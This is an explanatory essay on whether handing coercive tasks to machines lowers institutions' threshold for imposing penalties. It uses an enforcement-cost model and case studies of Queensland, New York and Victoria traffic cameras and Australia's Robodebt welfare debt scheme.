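# Does Delegating to Machines Make Institutions Quicker to Use Coercion?

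## What a lower threshold for coercion would mean

Governments, armies and firms regularly make people do things they would rather not do. A police force arrests a suspect, a welfare office reclaims money it believes it overpaid, and a bank closes the account of a customer it suspects of fraud. Such acts take staff time and sometimes put employees in danger. The employees may also dislike the work, and someone may have to answer for it if it goes wrong. For these reasons, institutions let many cases go. Machines can now do part of the work, often with less of these burdens, so institutions that hand coercion to machines may use it more readily, over smaller matters and on weaker evidence.

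### Coercion and delegation

Coercion is the use of force, penalties or the withdrawal of something people depend on to make them comply or to punish them for not complying. Many philosophers use a narrower definition. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped most later work, concentrated on threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's conditions require that the coercer tell the target some action will have a bad consequence, and that the target believe this and then hold back. Police who handcuff a man without a word have not coerced him in this sense. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, finds that result perverse and defends an older view, in which a powerful party coerces by using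 its power to constrain what someone else can do, whether through a threat or by disabling the person directly. The older view suits machines better because software can stop a payment or lock an account with no threat beforehand.

The definition also covers private institutions. John Stuart Mill thought that people "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes to show how far his idea of coercion extended beyond the state. Coercion is not always wrong, since few people believe that a society could do without it. A sanction is a penalty short of physical force, such as a fine, a stopped benefit, a closed account or a debt notice like those Australia's automated Robodebt scheme sent to welfare recipients.

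Delegation to machines means giving a machine part of a coercive act: finding the case, deciding it or carrying it out. Under remote control, a person still makes the decision and operates the machine from a distance, as the pilot of an armed drone does. A machine that follows fixed rules, such as a speed camera, applies a test that someone wrote in advance. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes how such agents could search government payments for fraud, or watch street cameras for traffic violations and issue the citations themselves. Kolt expects that officials may eventually also let them choose which laws to enforce and against whom.

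These machines relieve staff in different ways. A drone keeps its pilot out of danger but still needs a pilot, who can hesitate. A camera works without anyone at the roadside, but it detects only the type of breach it was built to detect. An agent could take over some of the investigation and judgement that fixed rules cannot handle, work that takes up much of the remaining staff time.

### The cost of acting

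Suppose that a case is worth v to an institution. The value may lie in money recovered, harm prevented or a target met. The institution acts when v exceeds c, the full cost of acting:

c = money + risk to its own people + reluctance of those who must act + expected blame

All four parts are in dollars, so that danger or reluctance counts as the sum the institution would pay to avoid it. The threshold is the least a case must be worth before the institution acts, and it equals c. If there are M cases, and F(c) is the share of them worth c or less, the number of coercive acts is

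N = M[1 − F(c)]

The money part of this comes from the economics of enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked how many offences a society should put up with, given that catching offenders costs money. Becker's society minimises a total loss:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences and D is the net damage they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p is the probability that an offence ends in conviction, and f is the punishment. The coefficient b measures what a punishment costs society for each dollar it costs the offender. It is about zero for a fine, which only transfers money, and well above one for prison. Raising p or f deters offences but makes enforcement or punishment more expensive, so the best policy usually leaves some offenders unpunished.

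Technology affects C. Becker listed fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control" among the things that make convictions cheaper, and noted an official estimate that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90% of police costs. In his model, better police technology lowers the best punishment, whether or not it raises the best probability of conviction, because a society that can catch offenders cheaply has less need to deter others with harsh punishments. Becker suggested that this might explain why punishments had grown milder as policing improved.

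That prediction is about a society that weighs every cost, including the offender's. In practice, agencies enforce the law. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, dating from 1970) accepted that enforcement is costly and therefore never complete, but pointed out that an agency does not fully count the costs it imposes on other people, including innocent ones. Agencies also justify their budgets by activity. In fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check fur and textile labels and settled 213 cases, for $1,272,000 plus overhead, or roughly $6,000 per settled case. Stigler complained that the agency had no way to tell whether this was too much enforcement or too little. Without such a measure, agencies go after "numerous, easy cases to dress up" their record. Both v and c in the model are therefore the institution's own figures, and society might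 value the same case quite differently.

The other three parts of c get little attention in either essay. Danger to officers appears at most as something that wages must cover. Reluctance comes up in passing, when Becker remarks that judges and juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very high. The theory leaves out the police officer or clerk who would rather not act, and the manager who fears a scandal. Yet a machine might remove these parts of c even where it saves no money.

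The threshold for coercion also depends on how much each additional case costs. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1992) separates fixed costs, which stay the same however many people offend, from variable costs, which rise with the number of offenders. An agency that replaces investigators with an expensive computer system may spend as much as before, but most of its costs are then fixed, so each additional case adds little to the total.

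Surveillance shows how large such a fall can be. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a GPS device that police had used to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, and this set a threshold that only an unusually important investigation could meet. Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. A covert tail on foot by five federal agents costs about $250 an hour, or $168,000 for four weeks of round-the-clock surveillance. Soltani calculated that GPS tracking is 28 times cheaper than having officers follow the suspect, as reported in IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*.

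### An invented agency

Suppose an agency has 100,000 suspected cases, with values spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. Delegating most of the work to machines cuts the cost of acting on a case from $900 to $100. Suppose also that the share of its actions that are wrong rises from 5% to 25%.

| | Cost of $900 per case | Cost of $100 per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases acted on | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Average value of those cases | $950 | $550 |
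| Wrongful acts | 500 | 22,500 |
| Total cost to the agency | $9 million | $9 million |

The number of acts rises ninefold and the number of wrongful acts rises 45-fold. The higher error rate is an assumption, made for two reasons. A case is often worth little because the evidence is thin, and an agency that can act for $100 has less reason to check first. If the original 10,000 cases keep their error rate of 5%, the assumption implies that 27.5% of the 80,000 added cases are wrong. A machine could be more accurate than that, but even at a steady 5%, wrongful acts would rise to 4,500. To hold them at 500, the agency would have to cut its error rate to about 0.6%.

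The bottom row of the table shows that the agency's total cost is the same as before, so it could not tell from its own accounts that anything had gone wrong. The added loss falls on the people it wrongly pursues. If each of them loses $400 in time, money and worry, their combined loss rises from $200,000 to $9 million. Stigler argued that in principle the legal system should reimburse the defence costs of people whom courts acquit, and count this as a cost of enforcement. An agency that does not reimburse these costs has no reason to include them in c.

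How far the threshold falls depends on which costs the machine lowers. Suppose the original $900 was $600 in staff time and $100 each for danger, reluctance and expected blame. Software that cut staff time to $50 and changed nothing else would lower the threshold to $350, and the agency would act on 65,000 cases. To reach $100, the software would have to lower the other costs too. This is a reason to study the costs one at a time.

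If c fell to zero, the agency would act on practically every case. Kolt calls this "perfect enforcement", the detection and punishment of every breach of a rule, however small, and thinks it would probably make society worse. People could no longer resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and someone who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court could hear the challenge. Stigler had noticed that when the public does not really want a law enforced to the letter, as with drinking or ordinary speeding, legislators can leave the law alone and limit enforcement by keeping its budget small. That works only while each case is expensive. If all the invented agency's costs were in money, the $9 million that used to pay for 10,000 acts would now pay for 90,000.

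On the other hand, a lower threshold leaves less room for political influence or personal bias in choosing cases. An agency that can pursue only one case in ten must choose, and it may choose badly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that no agency can pursue every technical violation, so enforcement is always selective and open to such influence and bias. Whether less selective enforcement is a gain depends largely on whether people would want the rule applied to everyone.

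### Why the count can mislead

Counting coercive acts before and after a machine arrives can't by itself show a lower threshold, because the count, N, also depends on M, the number of cases the agency finds. If the invented agency finds 200,000 cases instead of 100,000 and its threshold stays at $900, it will act 20,000 times, twice as often as before, though it is no readier to coerce. Predictive policing, in which software picks out areas for extra patrols, can have this effect. Van Toorn, O’Neill and colleagues describe in *Automation* how police send more officers to an area that the software marks as high-risk, the officers make more arrests there, and the arrests then seem to justify the label.

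Extra acts of this kind are still expansion, meaning coercive acts that would not have happened without the machine. Expansion can come from a lower threshold, more cases or both, and the kind of case pursued usually helps to show which. When the threshold falls, the agency starts to pursue smaller matters, and the average value of a case in the example drops from $950 to $550. If only M rises and the new cases resemble the old ones, the average stays at $950. A record of the smallest debt or slightest offence that an agency pursues can therefore be more informative than the total number of acts.

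A machine may also substitute for another form of coercion, whether harsher or milder. Courts use electronic ankle monitors, for example, to track defendants awaiting trial. In *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, Rivera (2022) studied their use in Cook County, Illinois, where some people wearing monitors would otherwise have been in jail and others would have gone free. Monitoring is a milder substitute for jail for the first group and an expansion of coercion for the second, so a count of monitors alone would not separate the two. Rivera found that, compared with jail, monitoring led to more low-level misconduct before trial but to better case outcomes and less costly reoffending later. Compared with release, it reduced missed court dates and low-level crime but led to new cases because people broke the terms of the monitoring. Rivera judges monitoring an adequate substitute for jail, but doubts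 that it prevents enough serious crime to justify its use on people whom judges would probably have released.

Coercion can become more common because the law has changed, even when the technology has not. San Francisco's pretrial monitors are locked ankle bracelets that, as California Policy Lab's *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco* explains, alert the Sheriff's Office when someone breaks the terms of release. Before 2018 the county rarely put more than 100 people a year on them, and by 2020 the figure was over a thousand. The main cause was a 2018 court ruling that required judges to consider whether a defendant could afford bail, so cheaper tracking cannot explain the whole increase.

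If a machine makes punishment more likely, deterrence pushes the count the other way, because people offend less and M shrinks. To a first approximation, an offender weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction deters as much as a $100 fine that is sure to be imposed. Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes across American states that found fewer offences where conviction was more likely. The likelihood of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of sentences, though comparisons between states cannot rule out other causes. In the invented agency, with the threshold at $100, M would have to fall from 100,000 to about 11,000 for the agency to act as rarely as it did before the machine. If M fell further, the agency would act less often than before, even though it had become far readier to act.

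But deterrence cannot shrink the part of M that consists of mistaken suspicions, because innocent people cannot offend less. Punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence for everyone else, as Stigler noted, because obeying the law then offers less protection. Offenders also adapt. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm, while the firm can redesign the conduct to escape detection. In the model, unless the regulator invests enough, better monitoring only gives it more violations to process, and total harm does not fall. This result is theoretical, but it describes a way N could rise for years without deterring harm.

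### What would count as evidence

The best test would be a randomised trial, in which chance decides which offices or districts receive the machine. Any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance can then be attributed to the machine. Institutions seldom agree to such trials, so researchers look for situations that resemble them. Rivera's study relies on the nearly random assignment of bond court judges to cases. Some judges order monitoring more often than others, so similar defendants are treated differently depending on which judge they happen to get.

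Researchers can also use a staggered introduction, in which a machine reaches different towns in different years. They can compare the towns that have it with those that don't yet, provided that the order did not depend on where trouble was already growing. A before-and-after comparison needs a control group, a similar place without the machine, to show what would have happened anyway. Matching gives weaker evidence. The research organisation MDRC studied electronic monitoring in four American jurisdictions by pairing monitored defendants with others who looked alike in the records, but a judge may have seen something in the courtroom that never reached the records. A before-and-after count with no comparison group is weaker still. Whatever the design, the study has to run long enough for deterrence to appear.

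The number of penalties, their severity and the errors made in imposing them need separate measures because they can change in different directions. An agency that replaces 10,000 fines of $500 with 90,000 fines of $50 punishes nine times as many people but collects less in total ($4.5 million instead of $5 million). Whether it has become more coercive depends on how one weighs the number of fines against their severity, and a combined index would hide that choice.

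Errors are the hardest to count. Appeals miss many of them, since a person who faces a small fine may well pay it rather than spend a day proving a mistake. Machines also change how errors are distributed. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, imagine a caseworker with an odd prejudice who handles 12 cases a day and so affects about 3,000 people a year. Someone who suspects unfair treatment might be able to see a different caseworker. If the same prejudice is built into software that all 300 caseworkers in an organisation must use, it can affect 900,000 people a year, and seeing a different caseworker would not help any of them.

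## Traffic cameras and the price of each penalty

Traffic cameras mainly lower the money part of c. An officer at the roadside deals with one driver at a time, while a camera can photograph thousands of vehicles a day. Camera programmes also keep unusually full records, so researchers can see where the saving comes from, how drivers respond and what happens to mistakes.

### From photograph to fine in Queensland

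Before November 2021, only police officers at the roadside enforced seatbelt law in Queensland, Australia. Cameras now photograph the front seats of passing vehicles, and image-recognition software flags drivers who seem to be using a phone and people who seem to be wearing a seatbelt incorrectly or not at all. An employee of the company that runs the cameras checks each flagged image. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then check the images the company passes on and decide whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) provides the figures for 2024, and the percentages are calculated from them.

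| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of previous stage | Share of all assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – | 100% |
| Checks by the company's reviewers | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Cases reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

The software can assess the same photograph for both phones and seatbelts, so there were fewer vehicles than assessments. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

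Nearly all the labour saved comes from the first stage. The programme made about 1,800 assessments for each fine, but the company's staff had to check only about 24 of them. If each check takes five seconds, checking all 208.4 million assessments by eye would take about 170 full-time staff, while checking 2.7 million takes about two. Many of the fines would probably not have been issued without the cameras, since officers could never have looked into so many cars, but the audit gives no earlier count of police fines for comparison.

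Many of the offences are also minor. *Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, for example under the arm, rather than not wearing one. If officers used to let most such cases go, the number of cases has risen and the threshold for a fine has also fallen. Testing this would require a breakdown of the fines police issued before 2021.

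The auditors regarded the human checks as a useful control, but they criticized the transport department for not carrying out a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras, which state policy has required since September 2024. Without one, the department could not know whether it had found all the risks. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used and no department-wide rules for overseeing them. These findings don't show that the fines were wrong, and the table doesn't count wrongful fines. The department checks each week that the software's results agree with human assessments, but this will miss any mistake that the software and the reviewers both make.

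### What a penalty costs the driver

In Becker's model, cheaper detection should lead to milder punishment. New York City's speed cameras fit this prediction. The city transportation department's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024) reports that the owner of a speeding vehicle pays $50 however fast it was going. The ticket adds no licence points and does not affect insurance. A first speeding ticket from a police officer costs $90 to $600 plus an $88 surcharge, and brings 4 to 11 points. In money alone, the officer's ticket costs between 3.6 and 14 times as much. A camera that catches a driver every time deters roughly as much as an officer who issues the cheapest ticket 28% of the time.

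Queensland, by contrast, doubled its seatbelt fine to about A$1,000 in 2022, months after it began fining drivers caught by the cameras, as part of a campaign against road deaths (InDaily Queensland, *Seat belt fines doubled to $1000*, 2022). By 2026–27 the penalty was A$1,295 and four demerit points, which can lead to the loss of a licence. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026) found that courts had given smaller fines than this to almost 98% of drink drivers in the general range between 2020 and 2024, although courts also disqualify such drivers. The department proposed a minimum court fine of A$1,295 for drink driving, a more dangerous offence, to match the seatbelt fine.

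Cheaper detection therefore does not reliably lead to milder penalties. A government that wants fewer road deaths may raise both the chance of a fine and its size, and it gains income from each.

### More tickets, then fewer

New York shows how expansion and deterrence can follow each other. The city has more than 2,200 speed cameras near schools. State law allowed them to issue tickets only on weekdays between 6 am and 10 pm until August 2022, when they began to run all day, every day. In the first three weeks they issued 513,777 tickets, 70% more than in three weeks of July, according to an analysis in Streetsblog New York City's *Sin City*. The cameras still issued tickets only to drivers at least 11 miles per hour over the limit, so in the terms of the model, M rose while the threshold stayed the same.

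Over the next two years, tickets for nights and weekends fell by 40%, which is consistent with drivers having learned that the cameras were on. The yearly total still rose, from 5.76 million in 2022 to 5.93 million in 2023, the first full year of the longer hours. A city can therefore punish more people than before even when its cameras have a strong deterrent effect.

NYC DOT also reports that the average camera issued 94% fewer tickets a day in 2023 than in 2014. Some of that drop may only reflect where the city put its cameras. If the first ones went on the worst streets, later ones would have recorded fewer offenders and lowered the average.

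Drivers also evade the cameras with covered, defaced and fake licence plates, which now make more than 3 million camera records a year unusable. The city rejected about 10% of records at the start of the programme and 45% in 2023. That increase would cut tickets by 39% even if driving did not change. After adjusting for this, tickets per camera still fell by about 90%. Evasion therefore explains little of the long-term decline, but it makes tickets a worse measure of speeding each year.

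The city cites the low rate of repeat offending as further evidence of deterrence, since 74% of the vehicles ticketed in 2023 received only one or two tickets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who seldom speed would get few tickets anyway. The other 26% of vehicles received about 61% of the tickets. Nearly 12,000 vehicles received more than 20 tickets each, and the city found that these were five times as likely as an ordinary driver's vehicle to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. A flat $50 fine evidently does little to deter their drivers.

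### Crashes

Crashes matter more than tickets and are harder to hide. The city compared streets where it installed cameras in 2022 with stretches of the same streets more than a quarter of a mile from any camera. Between 2021 and 2023, injuries and deaths fell from 1,085 to 1,052 near the new cameras and rose from 3,068 to 3,415 on the comparison stretches. The city describes this as 14% fewer injuries and deaths, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between a 3% fall and an 11% rise. Injuries and deaths near the cameras were about 13% lower than if they had followed the trend on the comparison stretches.

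This design could overstate the cameras' effect. The law directs the city to put cameras where speeds and crash records are worst, and a street chosen after an unusually bad year will tend to improve with or without a camera. Drivers might also slow down for the camera and speed up after it, which would make the comparison stretches more dangerous.

The change in hours makes a better test, because the cameras were already in place. In the year after the change, injuries during the new night and weekend hours fell by 7.6% at camera sites and rose by 1.4% at sites without cameras. During the old daytime hours, when enforcement had not changed, injuries rose by 3.7% at camera sites and by 5.6% elsewhere. Camera sites therefore did about 2 percentage points better than other sites during the old hours and 9 points better during the new ones. The difference, about 7 points, is a reasonable estimate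 of the effect of the longer hours. The city gives no margin of error for these figures, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports a similar result for an earlier period, 2019 to 2021. The study, led by Jingqin Gao, covered more than 1,800 cameras. Crashes fell by 14% and speeding violations by 75% over time, and most cameras had a strong effect within six months. The team modelled the time between crashes instead of counting crashes per year, so it could include cameras installed on different dates and use shorter periods of data.

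But the study covers the pandemic, when traffic changed for many other reasons, and speeding rose sharply at some of the cameras. A camera also can't record violations before it is installed, so the 75% figure covers only the decline after installation. One of the 14% figures counts injuries and deaths and the other counts crashes, at different cameras in different years, so they don't confirm each other. Together they still make it likely that New York's cameras prevent some crashes. Much of the added coercion therefore does some good, unlike the wrongful acts in the invented agency.

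### Do cameras replace police stops?

A camera ticket might also replace a traffic stop. This could be much better for the driver even if the fine is the same, because a stop, unlike a mailed ticket, can lead to a search, an arrest or violence. New York's cameras also don't photograph the driver, so race or sex can't influence who gets a ticket at a given site.

New York police wrote 39% fewer speeding summonses after 2019, while the city expanded its cameras from 140 school zones to 750. The cameras may have replaced some police enforcement, but the pandemic or a change in police priorities could also explain the timing, and the city does not attribute the drop to the cameras. A convincing test would compare neighbourhoods that got cameras at different times.

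Substitution could account for only a small part of the camera tickets, so most must be expansion. If all 5.9 million tickets in 2023 had replaced police summonses, the 39% fall in summonses since 2019 would have to equal 5.9 million, and officers would have written about 15 million speeding summonses in 2019. That is implausible in a city of some eight million people.

Fewer traffic stops may not reduce people's encounters with police overall. The city's transportation commissioner praises cameras because they free officers "to fight other crime", and those officers will stop other people. In 2024 the police also doubled their traffic safety summonses on ten dangerous roads, from 27,781 to 55,597. Serious offences may keep officers at the roadside as well. Queensland police still catch about 48% of the drivers detected at more than 40 kilometres per hour over the limit, according to the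 Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Departmental Brief on the Transport and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026).

### Mistakes at volume

Queensland's worst known camera error was in the penalties, not the photographs. A second seatbelt offence within a year brings double demerit points, but when a driver is at fault for a passenger's belt, the doubling applies only if the passenger is under 16. The camera system doubled the points without being able to find out the passenger's age, which a police officer at the roadside could have done.

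According to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), the fault affected 1,842 people between November 2021 and August 2023. When officials found it, 121 of them were serving a suspension and another 505 had already served one wrongly. The transport minister apologised, and the department began reversing the points. The fines themselves were correct, so even a perfect check of every photograph would not have revealed the problem. Because the mistake was in the system, it affected everyone in that position throughout that period.

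Drivers who think a photograph is misleading face a different difficulty, because Queensland law presumes that the camera worked correctly. If a driver disputes this in court, the prosecution may bring engineers from Melbourne at a cost of A$8,000 to A$12,000, which the driver may have to pay after losing. Brown and Raj argue that this leads people to plead guilty whether or not they are guilty, and that the state can then cite the high rate of guilty pleas as proof that the system is accurate. They found no public figures on the system's error rate.

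The transport department disagrees that the law makes drivers prove their innocence. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* quotes the department as saying that the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows an offence. The council replies that once a court has seen a photograph with no visible belt, the driver in practice has to explain it. The department also refuses to release technical information that belongs to the camera company, and it doubts that courts would accept anyone outside the company as an expert on the cameras. If it is right about the courts, drivers who use their right to challenge the evidence will have little to support their case.

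Contesting a ticket is much easier in New York, where hearings are held online or by post, yet owners contest only about 3% of tickets. In 2023 judges dismissed 14% of the tickets that reached a hearing. The city reports that 99.7% of all tickets ended in a finding of guilt, but that figure counts everyone who paid without contesting. Contested tickets are presumably more doubtful than the rest, so the share of all tickets issued by mistake is probably well below 14%. It could still be well above 0.3%, since many owners don't contest a mistaken ticket when the fine is small.

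### Revenue without a measure of safety

Victoria runs a programme similar to Queensland's, with much weaker evidence that it works. Between July 2023 and September 2025, its cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles and police issued 188,493 phone and seatbelt fines. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software sent 147 images to human reviewers, who passed 7 to the police, who issued 6 fines. As in Queensland, people looked at roughly 24 flagged images for each fine. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office judged in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) that this checking worked well.

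The auditors could not tell whether the programme had made the roads safer, because the justice department had collected no figures beforehand on crashes linked to phones or seatbelts. Total road deaths rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, though the auditors warned that this does not show that the cameras failed.

Evidence on whether the cameras changed behaviour is mixed. The business case projected that offences would halve about every 12 months. The recorded share of road users breaking the rules did fall, from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% two years later, but two halvings would have brought it to 0.17%. In surveys in both 2022 and 2024, 52% of respondents admitted using a phone while driving. An outside evaluation found that a camera fine did less to change an offender's behaviour than a fine from a police officer or an appearance in court. If that holds elsewhere, penalties that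 are cheaper to issue also change behaviour less, and an agency would need more of them for the same effect.

The programme did meet its revenue target. The department had forecast A$81 million in fines by June 2025, and the auditors estimate that it raised about A$89 million. It would probably have raised less if offences had fallen as fast as planned. A programme that misses its safety target but beats its revenue target is easy to renew, even if no official wants drivers to keep offending. The government extended this one to 2030 in December 2024, before anyone had evaluated it. A new plan in January 2026 dropped fines revenue and the number of fines from its list of measures, and had no targets for some of the benefits it kept. The auditors expect the evaluation of crashes and deaths in May 2027.

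New York has tried to reduce the financial incentive to issue fines. Its camera company receives no share of them, and the money goes into the city's general budget rather than to specific safety projects that would then depend on it. The city still gains overall, since from 2014 to 2023 the cameras brought in $1.06 billion and cost $659 million, leaving about $400 million. NYC DOT notes that the city spent nearly six times as much on road safety as it raised from the cameras, but this counts only the money left after the cameras' costs. The city's road safety spending was about 2.2 times the total collected in fines.

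### Political limits

Since money no longer does much to limit the number of penalties, most of the restraint has to come from politics. New York's state legislature has set the number of camera zones, their hours and the size of the fine, and has authorised the programme only for limited periods. When it approved all-day operation in 2022, it dropped proposals to raise fines for repeat offenders, notify their insurers and suspend their vehicle registrations. The cameras could therefore catch more people, but each penalty remained as small as before. A government can also abolish cameras, as Ontario did with speed cameras in 2025.

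Queensland's dispute is mostly about passengers, who account for almost two-thirds of its camera-detected seatbelt fines. Until now, when an adult passenger wore a seatbelt incorrectly, the driver has paid the fine and taken the demerit points. After complaints that drivers could lose their licences over something largely outside their control, the government introduced a bill in 2026 to remove the points for passenger offences and let drivers name the passenger responsible. In June, the Queensland Government (2026) said drivers could start naming passengers on 1 December.

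The bill keeps the fine at A$1,295. It also makes adult passengers liable for offences that previously only a police officer could charge them with, because the driver can identify a passenger whom the camera can't.

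## Automated welfare debt recovery and the burden of proof

Welfare agencies usually start with weaker evidence than a traffic camera, which photographs the offence itself. An agency may have only two records that disagree, and someone then has to find out whether the person was overpaid. Caseworkers used to do most of this work, and their limited time kept the number of cases down. Some agencies have since automated record matching and left recipients to show that they owe nothing. This shifts the burden of proof, which includes both the duty to show that a claim is true and the work of doing so. The agency can then act with less work, even if establishing the truth takes as much as before.

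### From tax record to debt collector

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid through Centrelink, its welfare programme. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and question witnesses, reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes a process of five steps:

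1. Software compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or simply confirmed the figure, software divided the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.
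4. Where this average was too high for the benefit paid in a given fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The total became a debt, often with a 10% penalty that the department called a recovery fee.
5. The department collected the debt by cutting the person's current benefit, taking their tax refund or sending private debt collectors.

The third step caught people who answered honestly. Many confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct for the year. Nobody had warned them that the department would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not see where the mistake was.

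### A false debt of A$5,850

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Take a simplified rule under which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefit for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. On that figure, the benefit should have been lower by

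0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the debt is 13 × 450 = A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. The person owes nothing.

Another person might earn the same A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefit, hide it, and neither work nor claim for the rest of the year. The department would hold the same two figures, A$26,000 from the employer and nothing declared, and averaging would again produce a debt of A$5,850. This time the debt would be too small, because the person should have received little or no benefit. The matched records are the same for the honest claimant and the dishonest one, so somebody has to get payslips to tell them apart.

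Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the royal commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. People with irregular work are also among the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it covered. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

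### Who pays for the evidence

Centrelink had been matching its records with tax data since 2004. A compliance officer would review the file, contact the recipient and, if the records still didn't match, use the department's legal powers to get detailed payment records from the employer. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, listed the new system's main savings in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The first one listed was that the department would no longer use these powers, because recipients would now have to supply the information.

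Let e be the agency's cost of establishing the facts of a case, r the recipient's cost of doing so, and k all the agency's other costs. Under the old process, the threshold was e + k. Once recipients have to supply the evidence, the threshold falls to k, while the total cost to everyone is r + k. If r is larger than e, the new process costs society more per case even though it costs the agency less.

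For Robodebt, r was probably larger. An officer could compel an employer to answer, but a former employee could only ask, and some employers had gone out of business. The department demanded evidence of income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters to push people online. As with small traffic fines, people could find it easier to pay a mistaken debt than to disprove it, and the department would then record the payment as a successful recovery.

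Many people never had the chance to respond. The department wrote to the addresses in its files, some years out of date, and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's conclusion from those pilots that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they would be based on averages.

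Critics at the time cited a lower error rate of about 20%, which was the share of cases in which the department contacted someone and then raised no debt. Glenn objected that the share had been much the same when officers investigated. But officers had usually based debts on evidence from an employer, whereas most of the new debts were based on averages. The 20% figure includes only the mistakes that the department caught before it raised a debt, so the true error rate could have been much higher.

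Several people appealed to a tribunal and won because it found that an average of their income could not prove a debt. According to the commission, the department corrected each of those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told the legal magazine LSJ that when government makes disadvantaged people disprove something, many will be unable to.

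### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The old process found about 300,000 mismatches a year. Glenn reports that officers investigated only the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk, because the department could not afford to look into the rest. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 letters a week. At that rate, the first batch of 866,857 mismatches would take 43 weeks to work through, compared with 43 years at the old rate.

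The change came in stages, so the effect of shifting the burden of proof can be partly separated from the effect of the software.

| Stage | Cases | Who gathered the evidence | Who did the processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year | Staff | Staff |
| Interim process from July 2015 | 100,000 in total | Recipients | Staff |
| Estimate for 2016–17 | 783,000 | Recipients | Mostly software |

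In the interim stage, staff did by hand what the software would later do. Their caseload was five times the old yearly figure, and the estimate for the automated system was about eight times the interim caseload. The department may have assigned more staff to the work in 2015, which would explain some of the first increase. The second increase is a forecast, and the department paused the system in January 2017 after a public outcry. Still, the table suggests that much of the expansion came from a decision to stop checking with employers, which needed no new technology.

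Robodebt is better evidence of a lower threshold than any of the traffic camera evidence. Centrelink already knew about the mismatches and had chosen not to pursue most of them, whereas Queensland's cameras found offences that nobody would otherwise have seen. The 866,857 cases covered three years, about 289,000 a year, so the yearly number of suspected cases, M, had hardly changed. The department also pursued cases from several years at once, which added to the total. Even if the new system replaced all 20,000 of the old yearly investigations, more than 97% of the cases planned for 2016–17 would have been additional.

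As the model predicts, the added cases were also worth less. The commission thought the 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the money. It found that the department had overestimated the number of new debts and their average size. Some debts may have been too small to cover the cost of collecting them, but nobody knows how many.

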